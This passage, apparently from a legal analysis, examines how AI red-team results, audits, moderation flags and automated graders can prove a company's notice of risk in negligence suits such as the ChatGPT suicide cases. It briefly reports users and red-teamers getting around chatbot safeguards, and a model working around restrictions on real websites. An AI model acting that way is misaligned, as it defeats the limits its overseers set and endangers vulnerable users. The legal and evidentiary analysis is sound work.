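The red-teamers' 120 dangerous answers can prove notice even though they do not show how often patients get one. If the company had the results before the overdose, it knew that the assistant could recommend a dangerous dose, which even one dangerous answer would have shown.

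The company will probably reply that the red-teamers used tricks no patient would try. The claimant's lawyer should sort the 120 conversations by how the red-teamers got the dangerous answer. If 8 of them involved only an ordinary question about two medicines, those 8 are better evidence of notice than the other 112. The lawyer also needs the dates, the version of the assistant and the names of the people who received the results.

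Judge Seeborg's distinction between self-harm and harm to others affects which tests prove notice. The Daily Journal reports that, according to the complaints in that dispute, a man killed his mother and then himself after hundreds of hours with ChatGPT. A state suit concerns her death and the federal suit concerns his. Tests in which ChatGPT responded badly to suicidal users would therefore be much stronger evidence of notice in the federal suit.

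Notice also includes what a company should have known. Suppose again that the 500 test prompts each asked about a single common drug, while the assistant gives dangerous answers in 3% of conversations about one unusual combination. A hundred prompts about that combination would have had a 95% chance of revealing the fault (1 − 0.97^100), but the claimant's lawyer knows which combination to try only because a patient overdosed. If the company had 1,000 combinations to check this way, it would have needed 100,000 prompts. An automated grader could grade that many answers, but pharmacists would struggle to.

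### Probability, severity and cost

A company can know about a danger and still not be negligent. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman outside her house. The club knew that batsmen had hit balls out of the ground before, but only about six times in 30 years. The House of Lords held that the club could reasonably ignore so small a risk.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed the comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A defendant is negligent if

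B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of injury without it and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution prevents only some injuries, the fair comparison is between its cost and the losses it would prevent. Jurors rarely hear the formula, since judges usually just tell them to ask what a reasonably careful company would have done.

In the medication case, 12 overdoses a year follow dangerous answers. Suppose that each does $500,000 of harm, and that for $2 million a year the company could run a second program that checks every dose and prevents nine of the 12. The checker would prevent $4.5 million of harm a year, so a careful company would buy it. But suppose it also blocks 1% of harmless answers, leaving about 20,000 patients a year without advice, and 1 in 5,000 of those patients guesses wrongly and overdoses. That adds four overdoses and reduces the benefit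 to $2.5 million, so the checker is still worth buying, but by only $500,000 a year.

The probability used to judge the company's fault must be the one it could have estimated when it made its decision. At release, the company had only the red-team test and the clean result on 500 prompts. The clean result was consistent with up to 12,000 dangerous answers a year, which would cause 240 overdoses if 1 in 50 of those answers led to an overdose. The audit later narrowed this range. Releasing the assistant on so little data and continuing to run it unchanged after the audit are separate decisions, and the claimant might prove that only one of them was careless.

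The severity of an injury can depend on the person at risk. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), the court held that an employer that knew a mechanic had only one good eye should have given him goggles, even if it did not need to give them to his colleagues. An AI company may likewise need to take more care with a user whose age or illness its system has recorded.

### What an industry standard proves

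Companies often defend their testing by showing that their competitors do the same. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held that following industry custom is not a complete defence. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. Custom is evidence of reasonable care, but the court decides what care the law requires. Even if every developer tests its medication assistant only with single questions, the claimant can still argue that all of them should test long conversations.

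The strength of compliance as evidence depends on what the standard covers. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, for example, describes how an organisation should identify and manage risks, but it sets no maximum failure rate. A company that follows it may have good procedures and still sell an assistant that fails too often.

Failing to meet a voluntary standard is evidence of carelessness, but the company may have had a good reason. Breaking a safety law is more serious. If the law was meant to prevent this kind of injury to people like the claimant, many American courts treat the violation as negligence in itself, and California courts presume negligence. Obeying the law is usually not a complete defence, because legislators often set only a minimum standard.

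### The ChatGPT cases

These questions are central to the suits against OpenAI. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California ordered 12 of them to be coordinated in San Francisco, over the objections of two sets of plaintiffs. By July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number to reach 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Swift thought the litigation could last for years. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had 33 suits by 1 December.

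The rulings so far have mostly been procedural. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. If OpenAI wins that argument, the plaintiffs will depend more on negligence, and therefore on evidence of what the company knew.

Eight state attorneys general made similar accusations when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also allege that it rushed from one model to the next with too little safety testing.

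One of the coordinated suits concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of a Google event, squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and neglected its own Preparedness Framework. Breaking an internal policy can be evidence of carelessness, but this policy deals with catastrophic risks, so breaking it would not by itself show carelessness about self-harm. The family would also need to show that the missing weeks of testing would probably have covered conversations like Adam's.

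### 377 flagged messages

The family's most detailed figures come from OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for harmful content. They allege that it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. They also say OpenAI claimed in its documentation that the software detects self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy".

A confidence score is a number that a classifier produces from the patterns it learned in training. The scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the messages with a self-harm score of 80% do concern self-harm. OpenAI warned developers in the documentation for an early version of its public moderation tool not to interpret the scores as probabilities. In September 2024 it announced a version whose scores it described as calibrated. An expert can test the calibration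 by having clinicians label a sample of messages at each score without seeing the scores. The sample should include messages from teenagers and from long conversations, because a classifier can be badly calibrated for those even if it is well calibrated overall.

If the scores were calibrated, between about 100 and 260 of the 377 messages concerned self-harm. The lower figure assumes the 23 highest scores were barely above 90%, the next 158 barely above 50% and the other 196 close to zero. The upper figure assumes every score was at the top of its range. Either figure would be alarming for one teenager, so the argument about notice doesn't depend on the exact number.

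The 99.8% is harder to interpret. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A program that never flagged anything would therefore be 99.95% accurate. Suppose instead that 99.8% is both the share of self-harm messages that the software catches and the share of other messages that it correctly leaves alone. A million messages would divide as follows:

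| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 499 | 1 | 500 |
| Other | 1,999 | 997,501 | 999,500 |
| Total | 2,498 | 997,502 | 1,000,000 |

Only 20% of the flags would be correct. A memorandum filed with the Superior Court of California cites OpenAI's claim of over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If each user sent ten messages a week, the software would raise about 14 million false alarms a week. Spending one minute reviewing each false alarm would take about 5,800 full-time staff.

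False alarms make human review an expensive precaution, but they hardly affect the cost of automatically showing a helpline number. The company could also look for accounts with many flags. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, someone who sends 100 messages a week would get a false flag about once every five weeks, and would almost never get 20 in one week by chance. The family alleges that Adam had over 20 flags a week by April 2025. False alarms can cluster, and a novelist writing about suicide might trigger hundreds, but a reviewer could check a short list of accounts with many flags.

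Dismissing Adam's flags because most flags are wrong would be the defence fallacy. By the end, he and ChatGPT were exchanging more than 650 messages a day. Even if they had done so from September 2024 until his death, random false alarms would account for only about 290 flags, and he used ChatGPT much less for most of that time.

OpenAI's logs could resolve several other doubts. The family alleges that flags rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April. A steady rise would produce only about 210 flags over those months, so the rest must come from the autumn or from weeks well above 20. The logs should also show who ran the software and when. The family alleges that OpenAI's own systems scored the messages in real time. If someone instead calculated the scores after Adam's death, they would show what OpenAI could have detected, not what it had on record. If OpenAI had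 the scores but no employee saw them, its lawyers may deny that it knew. The family could answer that a company that builds a system to flag messages should arrange for someone to respond to the flags.

The last image Adam uploaded allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk. OpenAI might argue that it therefore had no warning at the critical moment. But the family could argue that a careful company would have judged the image together with the months of flagged messages before it.

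Counts of words are much weaker evidence. The family alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. But chatbots write long replies, and a referral to a suicide prevention line also contains the word. A father in another of the suits told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*) that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with his son. That count also needs to be compared with how often ChatGPT uses those words with anyone who asks about ancient philosophy.

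### From 100% to 73.5%

The Raine complaint does compare single prompts with long conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI published a report on GPT-5 that also included results for GPT-4o. The family infers from the report that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o on self-harm instructions with single prompts, on which the model scored 100%. In tests with several rounds of conversation, it scored 73.5%.

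A failure rate of 26.5% is serious, but the longer tests may have used harder requests, so conversation length might not explain the whole difference. To separate the two effects, an expert would give the model the same requests both alone and late in a conversation.

OpenAI published the result nearly four months after Adam died. The result can support the claim that GPT-4o was defective, but the family needs earlier evidence to show that OpenAI knew about the defect. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had "learned over time" about weaker safeguards in long interactions, but it did not say when. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI learned this either in the shortened tests or in the months after launch. If OpenAI learned it only after April 2025, the family would have to prove that a careful company would have tested longer conversations sooner. They have a good argument for that, because OpenAI designed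 ChatGPT for conversation.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that he had described significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, dating from several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

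The earlier risk factors raise the probability that Adam would have been harmed without ChatGPT. If OpenAI could see them in his messages, they also strengthen the argument that it should have taken more care with him. The 100 referrals should be compared with the 377 flagged messages. If each referral responded to a different flagged message, just over a quarter of those messages received one. The content of ChatGPT's other replies matters more than the number of referrals, and only the transcripts can show it.

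TechSpot reports that OpenAI also blames misuse, arguing that Adam broke terms of service that forbid asking for advice about suicide. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that OpenAI says he disguised his intentions in order to get around the safeguards. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's rule against asking about suicide suggests that it foresaw such use. Red-team results may be the best evidence of foreseeability, since a company that has watched testers use a disguise can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen a user trying the same one.

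In a Florida suit over a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. General test results would not prove that OpenAI knew about one man's plans. To prove that, a claimant would look for flags on the gunman's account.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

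If red-team results can prove notice, a company may be tempted not to run the test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a product has a fault that would cause $10 million of injuries. A test that finds any such fault costs $100,000. If the company never tests, claimants can prove negligence only 40% of the time. If it finds the fault and leaves it, they succeed 90% of the time. Its expected costs are:

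| | Repair costs $3 million | Repair costs $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Do not test | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Test, and repair any fault | $0.7 million | $1.3 million |
| Test, but leave any fault | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |

Testing is worthwhile for the company when the repair is cheap. But if the repair costs $6 million, the company is best off not testing, even though the repair would prevent $10 million of injuries. So liability discourages testing most when the company expects the fault to be expensive to fix.

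Jurors may make this worse. In an experiment the economist Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to award higher punitive damages when a carmaker had compared the cost of a repair with the lives it would save. Companies are supposed to make this comparison under negligence law.

Courts can reduce the temptation not to test by treating a failure to test as negligence. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and required them to test their products. If claimants succeeded 90% of the time against companies that did not test, not testing would cost the company in the example $1.8 million, so it would test and repair. It is hard to prove what a test would have found if nobody ran it, but an expert can run it now on a preserved copy of the old version.

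### Privilege over red-team reports

Some companies have their lawyers commission the tests, hoping to keep the results confidential. American law protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product rule also gives some protection to documents prepared for an expected lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. The company may be able to withhold a lawyer's memo about the 120 dangerous answers, but an engineer who saw those answers must still describe them under oath if asked.

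Routine testing before release is hard to protect from disclosure in a lawsuit, because a company would do it even if nobody ever sued. Courts have applied this reasoning to reports on data breaches. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report, even though lawyers had commissioned it. The bank already had a contract with the firm for similar work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. The retailer Target had run two separate investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and one for its lawyers, and in 2015 a court let it withhold most of the lawyers' material.

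A company that relies on its tests to prove it was careful may also lose the right to withhold other tests on the same subject. Otherwise it could show the jury the 500 safe answers and hide the 120 dangerous ones. The claimant's lawyer should ask for a list of every safety test, including the abandoned ones, with dates and the reason for each.

### Safety improvements after an injury

A company may also hesitate to fix a fault if claimants can use the repair as evidence against it. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence therefore bars the use of later safety measures to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Judges can admit evidence of these measures for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes this.

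California's rule is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that the rule does not apply to strict product liability. Jurors in the coordinated ChatGPT cases might therefore hear about a later safeguard as evidence of a design defect, but be instructed not to use it as evidence of negligence. If the court decides that ChatGPT is a service, the strict liability claims could fail, which would end this use of the evidence. In the federal suit, Seeborg would normally apply Rule 407 and exclude the same safeguard as evidence of either a defect or negligence.

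The federal rule covers only measures taken after the claimant's injury. If the medication company corrects its assistant on 1 June, the rule protects the company against a patient who overdosed in May. A patient who overdoses in July because the correction was incomplete can use the correction to show that the company knew of the danger. An AI company that updates its system every few weeks will often face some claimants who were injured before a correction and others who were injured after it.

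Many federal courts also exclude evidence of a repair, such as a new filter, but admit an investigation, such as the report that explains why the old filter failed. An expert's comparison of the old and corrected versions of a product is hard to classify. If the old version gives 60 dangerous answers in 200 replays and the corrected version gives none, the first result describes the product that injured the claimant. The second is evidence of a later improvement, and the judge may allow it only if the company denies that the correction was possible.

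### Should the law protect candid tests?

Congress gave hospitals stronger protection in 2005. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, analyses of medical errors that hospitals prepare for specialised safety organisations are privileged, but patients' records are not. A similar law for AI could protect a red team's analysis while still letting claimants obtain logs and transcripts.

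Courts have mostly been unwilling to create such a privilege themselves. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeal court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews, partly because companies have other good reasons to carry them out. AI developers also have such reasons to test, including satisfying regulators and customers and protecting their reputation. Because independent experts are so scarce, a privilege could also deprive claimants of evidence they cannot easily replace.

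Another objection to the privilege is that, while it would remove the penalty for testing, it would also remove much of the pressure to fix what the tests find. In the example above, if the company could keep its results secret, claimants would again succeed only 40% of the time after it found a fault. Leaving the fault would then cost an expected $4 million, less than the $6 million repair.

Other proposals offer protection in exchange for outside scrutiny. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given developers certified by independent bodies a defence against some injury claims. Critics could fairly object that a certifier paid by developers has a reason to be lenient, and that an injured person should not lose a claim because an auditor missed a fault. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their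 systems in good faith. This would produce more evidence without hiding any of it, although outsiders can't see the internal versions of a company's systems.

### The records now accumulating

Companies are already publishing results that claimants can use. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around restrictions. The company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. If a similar action later injures someone, the claimant could use the report to prove that Anthropic had notice of the risk, and Rule 407 would not exclude evidence of the suspension because it came before the injury. Other AI companies may also find it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

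A company can be sued over its testing. Iowa's attorney general has brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Lawyers elsewhere will probably advise their clients to publish less.

Outside audits may make it harder for companies to stay silent about their test results. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, so missing a standard would be evidence of carelessness but not automatic proof of it. A company would also struggle to withhold an auditor's report by claiming it was prepared for a lawsuit, because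 the company would have commissioned it to keep a promise to the government.

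## Whether the court should admit the figures

A claimant who obtains the company's test results still has to get them admitted as evidence, and so does a company that wants to rely on its own results. An expert witness usually presents the figures, and American judges screen expert evidence before jurors hear it.

### The judge as gatekeeper

The modern screening rules come from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which, like *Havner*, concerned the drug Bendectin. Until then, many federal courts had asked only whether specialists generally accepted a method. The US Supreme Court told judges to assess reliability themselves and suggested that they consider

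- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it
- how often it gives wrong results
- whether there are standards for using it
- whether specialists generally accept it

None of these factors is decisive. Since *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), judges have also had to screen engineers and other technical experts.

The factor about wrong results is easy to misread in an AI case because it concerns errors in the expert's measurements, not errors by the product. A finding that an assistant gives dangerous answers in 60% of conversations is sound if the pharmacists who graded the answers rarely make mistakes, so the judge needs to know how often they are wrong.

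Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now sets out the requirements. Under the version in force since December 2023, the party offering the expert must show that it is more likely than not that

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- the expert used reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

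Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight and leaving them to the jury. A judge who thinks 500 prompts are too few to support an expert's conclusion should now exclude the conclusion instead of trusting jurors to discount it. Kaye and Stern's view that disputes about a well-designed study mostly concern its weight still holds, but only after the judge has found the study reliable enough.

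The "more likely than not" standard applies here to the expert's reliability, not to the claim. An expert may use sound methods to calculate a 37.5% probability that the claimant received a dangerous answer. That testimony can still help the jury, because other evidence may raise the probability above 50%.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. Evidence from AI tests is especially prone to this problem. For example, an expert may accurately report that an assistant gave no dangerous answers to 500 prompts, but the judge can admit that report and still exclude the conclusion that the assistant is safe, because the test can't support it.

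A judge can exclude even reliable evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. The word "substantially" favours admission. But numbers can influence jurors too much, and the court in *Collins* warned that mathematics "must not cast a spell" over them.

### California and England

Rule 702 will govern the federal suit against OpenAI before Judge Seeborg. The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in a California state court, where judges apply *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, sued the university over a clinical study. Its expert estimated the lost profits at about $200 million to more than $1 billion by assuming that Sargon would have become one of the world's leading implant makers. The company had earned about $100,000 in 1998. The trial judge excluded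 the expert's opinion, and the Supreme Court of California agreed.

Under *Sargon*, a judge must exclude an expert opinion that relies on material an expert cannot reasonably use, rests on reasons the material does not support, or is speculative. The judge must not choose between competing opinions that pass this test. California also keeps a general-acceptance test for new scientific techniques, and the DNA evidence in *Soto* had to satisfy it. A defendant might argue that an automated grader is such a technique.

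The social media cases in Los Angeles show how *Sargon* works in a large dispute about harm from software. Hundreds of plaintiffs allege that the design of the platforms damaged young users' mental health. Meta, Snap, Google and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, challenged 11 of the plaintiffs' experts. *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (Clough, 2025) reports that on 22 September 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed 10 of them to testify. The companies also invoked Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, but Kuhl held that the experts could testify about the platforms' own design and operation.

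Kuhl decided only that the jury could hear these experts, not that they were right, so the plaintiffs' lead lawyers overstated the ruling when they said it affirmed the strength of their scientific evidence. *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (Mekelburg, 2025) reports that she also barred all of the experts from discussing the companies' intent. A judge in the medication case could likewise let an expert explain what the red-team test found and what a second program to check doses would have prevented, but bar testimony that the company cared more about growth than about patients.

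English civil courts rely less on excluding evidence, since a judge normally decides the case without a jury. A party needs the court's permission to use an expert. The court must restrict expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires, and it can make the two sides share one expert. Experts owe their main duty to the court, not to whoever pays them, and if opinion on an issue varies, they must describe the range. An expert who gave only the 37.5%, when plausible inputs produced anything from 13% to 71%, would break that rule.

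In English criminal trials, which have juries, judges also consider reliability. The factors listed in the Criminal Practice Directions, taken largely from the Law Commission's proposals, include the quality of the expert's data, the validity of the methods and whether the expert has properly explained any margin of uncertainty.

### The clean result under Rule 702

In the medication case, an expert for either side needs the same records whichever figure is in dispute: the exact version of the assistant, its settings and standing instructions, the raw outputs, the written grading rules, and a list of everything the testers left out. The other side can grade the answers again from the raw outputs, but not from a summary score.

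The expert must also show where the 500 prompts came from, who chose them and whether the developers had used them to improve the assistant. If they had, the results would be poor evidence of how the assistant handles new prompts.

Whether 500 prompts are sufficient data depends on the opinion they are meant to support. They are enough to reject a failure rate of 1%, but not to show that dangerous answers are rarer than 3 in 10,000. The method is reliable if qualified people can recognise a dangerous dose and the grading rules did not change halfway through. Applying the results to this case is the weakest part, because the claimant's conversation may have been nothing like the test prompts.

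The company's best argument is that the test contradicts the claimant's accusation that its assistant often gives dangerous advice. The company can add that cross-examination will expose the test's limits. The claimant's best reply is that "zero failures" will sound to jurors like proof of safety, although the test covered none of the questions that matter. A sensible judge would probably admit the result if the expert gave the upper bound of 0.6% and described the prompts. If the claimant's only complaint is about an unusual combination that the test never included, excluding the result would be the better ruling.

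### The red-team test

The expert needs complete, dated transcripts of the 200 adversarial conversations, the instructions given to the red-teamers, and a record of every attempt, including abandoned ones. The expert also has to show who worked on which conversations, so that the court can judge how many independent trials there were.

The 120 dangerous answers are more than enough to show that the assistant could give such an answer. By themselves, they do not support an opinion about the risk to patients or about how this assistant compares with a safe one.

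The claimant may not need Rule 702 to prove notice. If the company's managers received a report of the 120 answers before the overdose, the claimant can offer the report to show that they knew of the danger. An employee can confirm when it arrived without giving an expert opinion. (The company may try to withhold it as privileged.)

The company's best objection is under Rule 403. Jurors who hear "60%" may think that most patients get dangerous advice, when the audit found a rate of 3 in 10,000. The judge could admit only the eight conversations in which the red-teamers asked nothing but an ordinary question, and exclude the percentage. That would remove most of the prejudice and keep most of the evidence's value for proving that the company had notice of the risk. If the company argues that its assistant can't produce such answers, the case for admitting all 120 conversations becomes much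 stronger.

### The audit

The court has the strongest reason to admit the audit. An expert must produce the list of conversations the auditors sampled from, the code or procedure that selected the 40,000, and each pharmacist's decision. Having two pharmacists independently grade some of the same conversations would help, because their rate of disagreement is evidence of how often the method goes wrong.

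Random sampling is a standard method, and 40,000 conversations are sufficient data for an overall rate, as long as the expert reports that the 95% interval for the 12 failures runs from about 6 to 21. But if the company had deleted conversations after users complained, or had excluded voice calls, a random sample of the remaining conversations could miss many of the failures. An expert who doesn't know how the company compiled the list of conversations cannot show that the data are sufficient.

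The audit is harder to apply to this claimant. If the claimant took an unusual combination of drugs, the overall rate may greatly understate their risk, so they should ask the judge to exclude any opinion that their own risk was 3 in 10,000. The company can reply that the figure is a fair starting point and that the claimant's expert can adjust it. That reply is persuasive only if the company has disclosed the data needed to do so.

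### Inconclusive answers and refusals

An expert can change an error rate without changing the data, by choosing how to treat answers that are neither right nor wrong. Courts already face this problem with firearms examiners, who compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether they came from the same gun. An examiner can report an identification, an elimination or an inconclusive result.

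In 2014, David Baldwin and colleagues at Ames Laboratory in Iowa published a study in which 218 examiners each compared 15 sets of cartridge cases. The researchers knew the true answers:

| | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,075 | 22 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 735 |
| Elimination | 4 | 1,421 |
| Total | 1,090 | 2,178 |

The false positive rate is the share of comparisons between different guns that examiners wrongly called identifications. Counting inconclusive results as acceptable answers gives a rate of 22 in 2,178, or 1.0%. Leaving them out, as a panel of presidential science advisers did in 2016, gives 22 in 1,443, or 1.5%. Some critics count them as errors, which gives an error rate of 34.8% for these comparisons.

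Each choice has a defence. The marks may be too poor for a decision, in which case "inconclusive" is the correct answer. Some laboratories also forbid examiners to eliminate a gun when its general features match. But examiners who know they are taking a test can avoid mistakes by declining to decide hard comparisons, and they may be less cautious in a real case.

It is more useful to ask how likely each result in the table is with the same gun and with different guns than to ask which rate is right. An identification was about 98 times as likely with the same gun as with different guns, while an inconclusive result was 33 times as likely with different guns as with the same gun. If casework resembles the study, a jury that treats "inconclusive" as neutral ignores evidence that favours the defendant. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court considered such studies and ruled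 4–3 that an examiner should not have testified without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun.

Refusals cause the same trouble in AI tests. Suppose the medication assistant declined to answer 200 of the 500 test prompts and told the user to ask a pharmacist. The test still finds no dangerous answers, but it now covers only 300 answers, so the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers rises from 0.6% to 1%. An assistant that refused all 500 prompts would also give no dangerous answers. Whether a refusal counts as a success depends on the claim. Refusing is safe if the patient then calls a pharmacist, but it may not be if the patient guesses.

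In the red-team test, the choice of which conversations to count can raise or lower the rate. If 40 of the 200 conversations ended in refusals and the claimant's expert leaves them out, the rate rises from 60% to 75%. If the red-teamers had begun 300 conversations and thrown away 100 harmless ones as uninteresting, the rate over all 300 would be 40%.

Estimates of rare failures are the most sensitive to these decisions. Suppose the pharmacists could not classify 30 of the 40,000 audited conversations because the patient had not given a weight or a diagnosis. Those are fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the conversations, but if all 30 were dangerous, there would be 42 failures instead of 12, and the estimate for a year would rise from 600 dangerous answers to 2,100. The expert should report the counts in every category and calculate the rate twice, once leaving out the unclassified conversations and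 once counting them as failures. A judge has good reason to distrust an expert who chose how to treat them after seeing the results.

### The proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so a party might avoid it by not calling one. An engineer could print an AI program's conclusion and hand the page to the court without knowing how the program works. Bellin, a law professor, writes in an abstract in the Legal Theory Blog post *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the culprit.

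Furman's committee, which advises the federal judiciary on evidence rules, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the draft published in August 2025, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the same four requirements as expert testimony. The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the draft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*.

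The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports in its May meeting papers that it held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the proposed rule because AI outputs often serve the same purpose as expert testimony. The Justice Department argued that existing rules were adequate and that the new one was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, but they disagreed about whether a party should ever be able to prove that an AI system is reliable without an expert.

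On 7 May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but did not send it forward. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". The committee wanted technologists and lawyers to examine the draft first. It would then decide whether to publish the draft again, and whether the courts needed the rule. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, calculates that the rule could not take effect before December 2029.

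The committee planned a symposium for October. LCJ, a group that campaigns for corporate defendants, urged the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* to ask how a party could challenge AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. By the autumn, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Lawyers with a trial in the next few years should therefore prepare to argue under the existing rules.

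The committee was also considering a rule on deepfakes, which could affect a claimant who has only a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Under the working draft, a company that called the screenshot a fake would first need some evidence of fabrication, such as a log that does not contain the conversation. The claimant would then have to show that the screenshot was more likely than not genuine. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta warned in October about the difficulty deepfakes could cause in court. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a challenge to a suspected deepfake. The committee took this as a reason to wait, but the judges could not have reported fakes that nobody noticed.

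### Would an automated grader's scores be covered?

Suppose the company had used an automated grader instead of pharmacists, and wanted an engineer to present the grader's scores. The revised Rule 707 would probably apply. The rule defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, and a grader decides whether each answer is dangerous. A pharmacist who gave the same judgement in court would be testifying as an expert. If the company instead called a statistician who relied on the scores, Rule 702 would apply directly, and the statistician would have to show that the grader was reliable.

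The assistant's own answer to the claimant is different, because the claimant offers "take eight tablets" as the event that caused the overdose, not as a correct opinion about the dose. The lawyers need to prove that the transcript is authentic, but not that the assistant's advice about doses is reliable. Similarly, a monitoring flag would fall under the rule if the company used it to prove that a conversation was dangerous, but probably not if the claimant used it to prove that the company had received a warning.

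The committee's draft note gives judges a checklist that is useful even without the rule. It includes whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, what records the system keeps or deletes, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. For a grader, the company should be able to produce the exact prompt and version, and a comparison of the grader's decisions with pharmacists' decisions on real dosing conversations.

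The note also suggests that studies showing a low error rate could sometimes replace an expert. This would be unsafe for rare failures, because most of the flags from an apparently accurate grader can be false. Someone has to explain that to the court, because it isn't clear from the accuracy figure alone.

Bellin proposes treating an AI system's statements as hearsay. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them outside court to prove that it is true, though there are many exceptions. According to Furman's report, hearsay is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That objection is weaker for a grader than for most AI evidence. If the company has kept the same version of the grader, an opposing expert can give it the same answers again, reword them and see whether its decisions change, which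 is impossible with an absent human witness.

The existing rules offer less help. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system by showing that it produces accurate results. But the Texas Law Review essay found only 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that dealt with authentication under that rule, and the party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of them. Judges can also turn to the AI chapter in the newest *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, but the manual is guidance, not law, and the company must still prove that this grader works on these answers.

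### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

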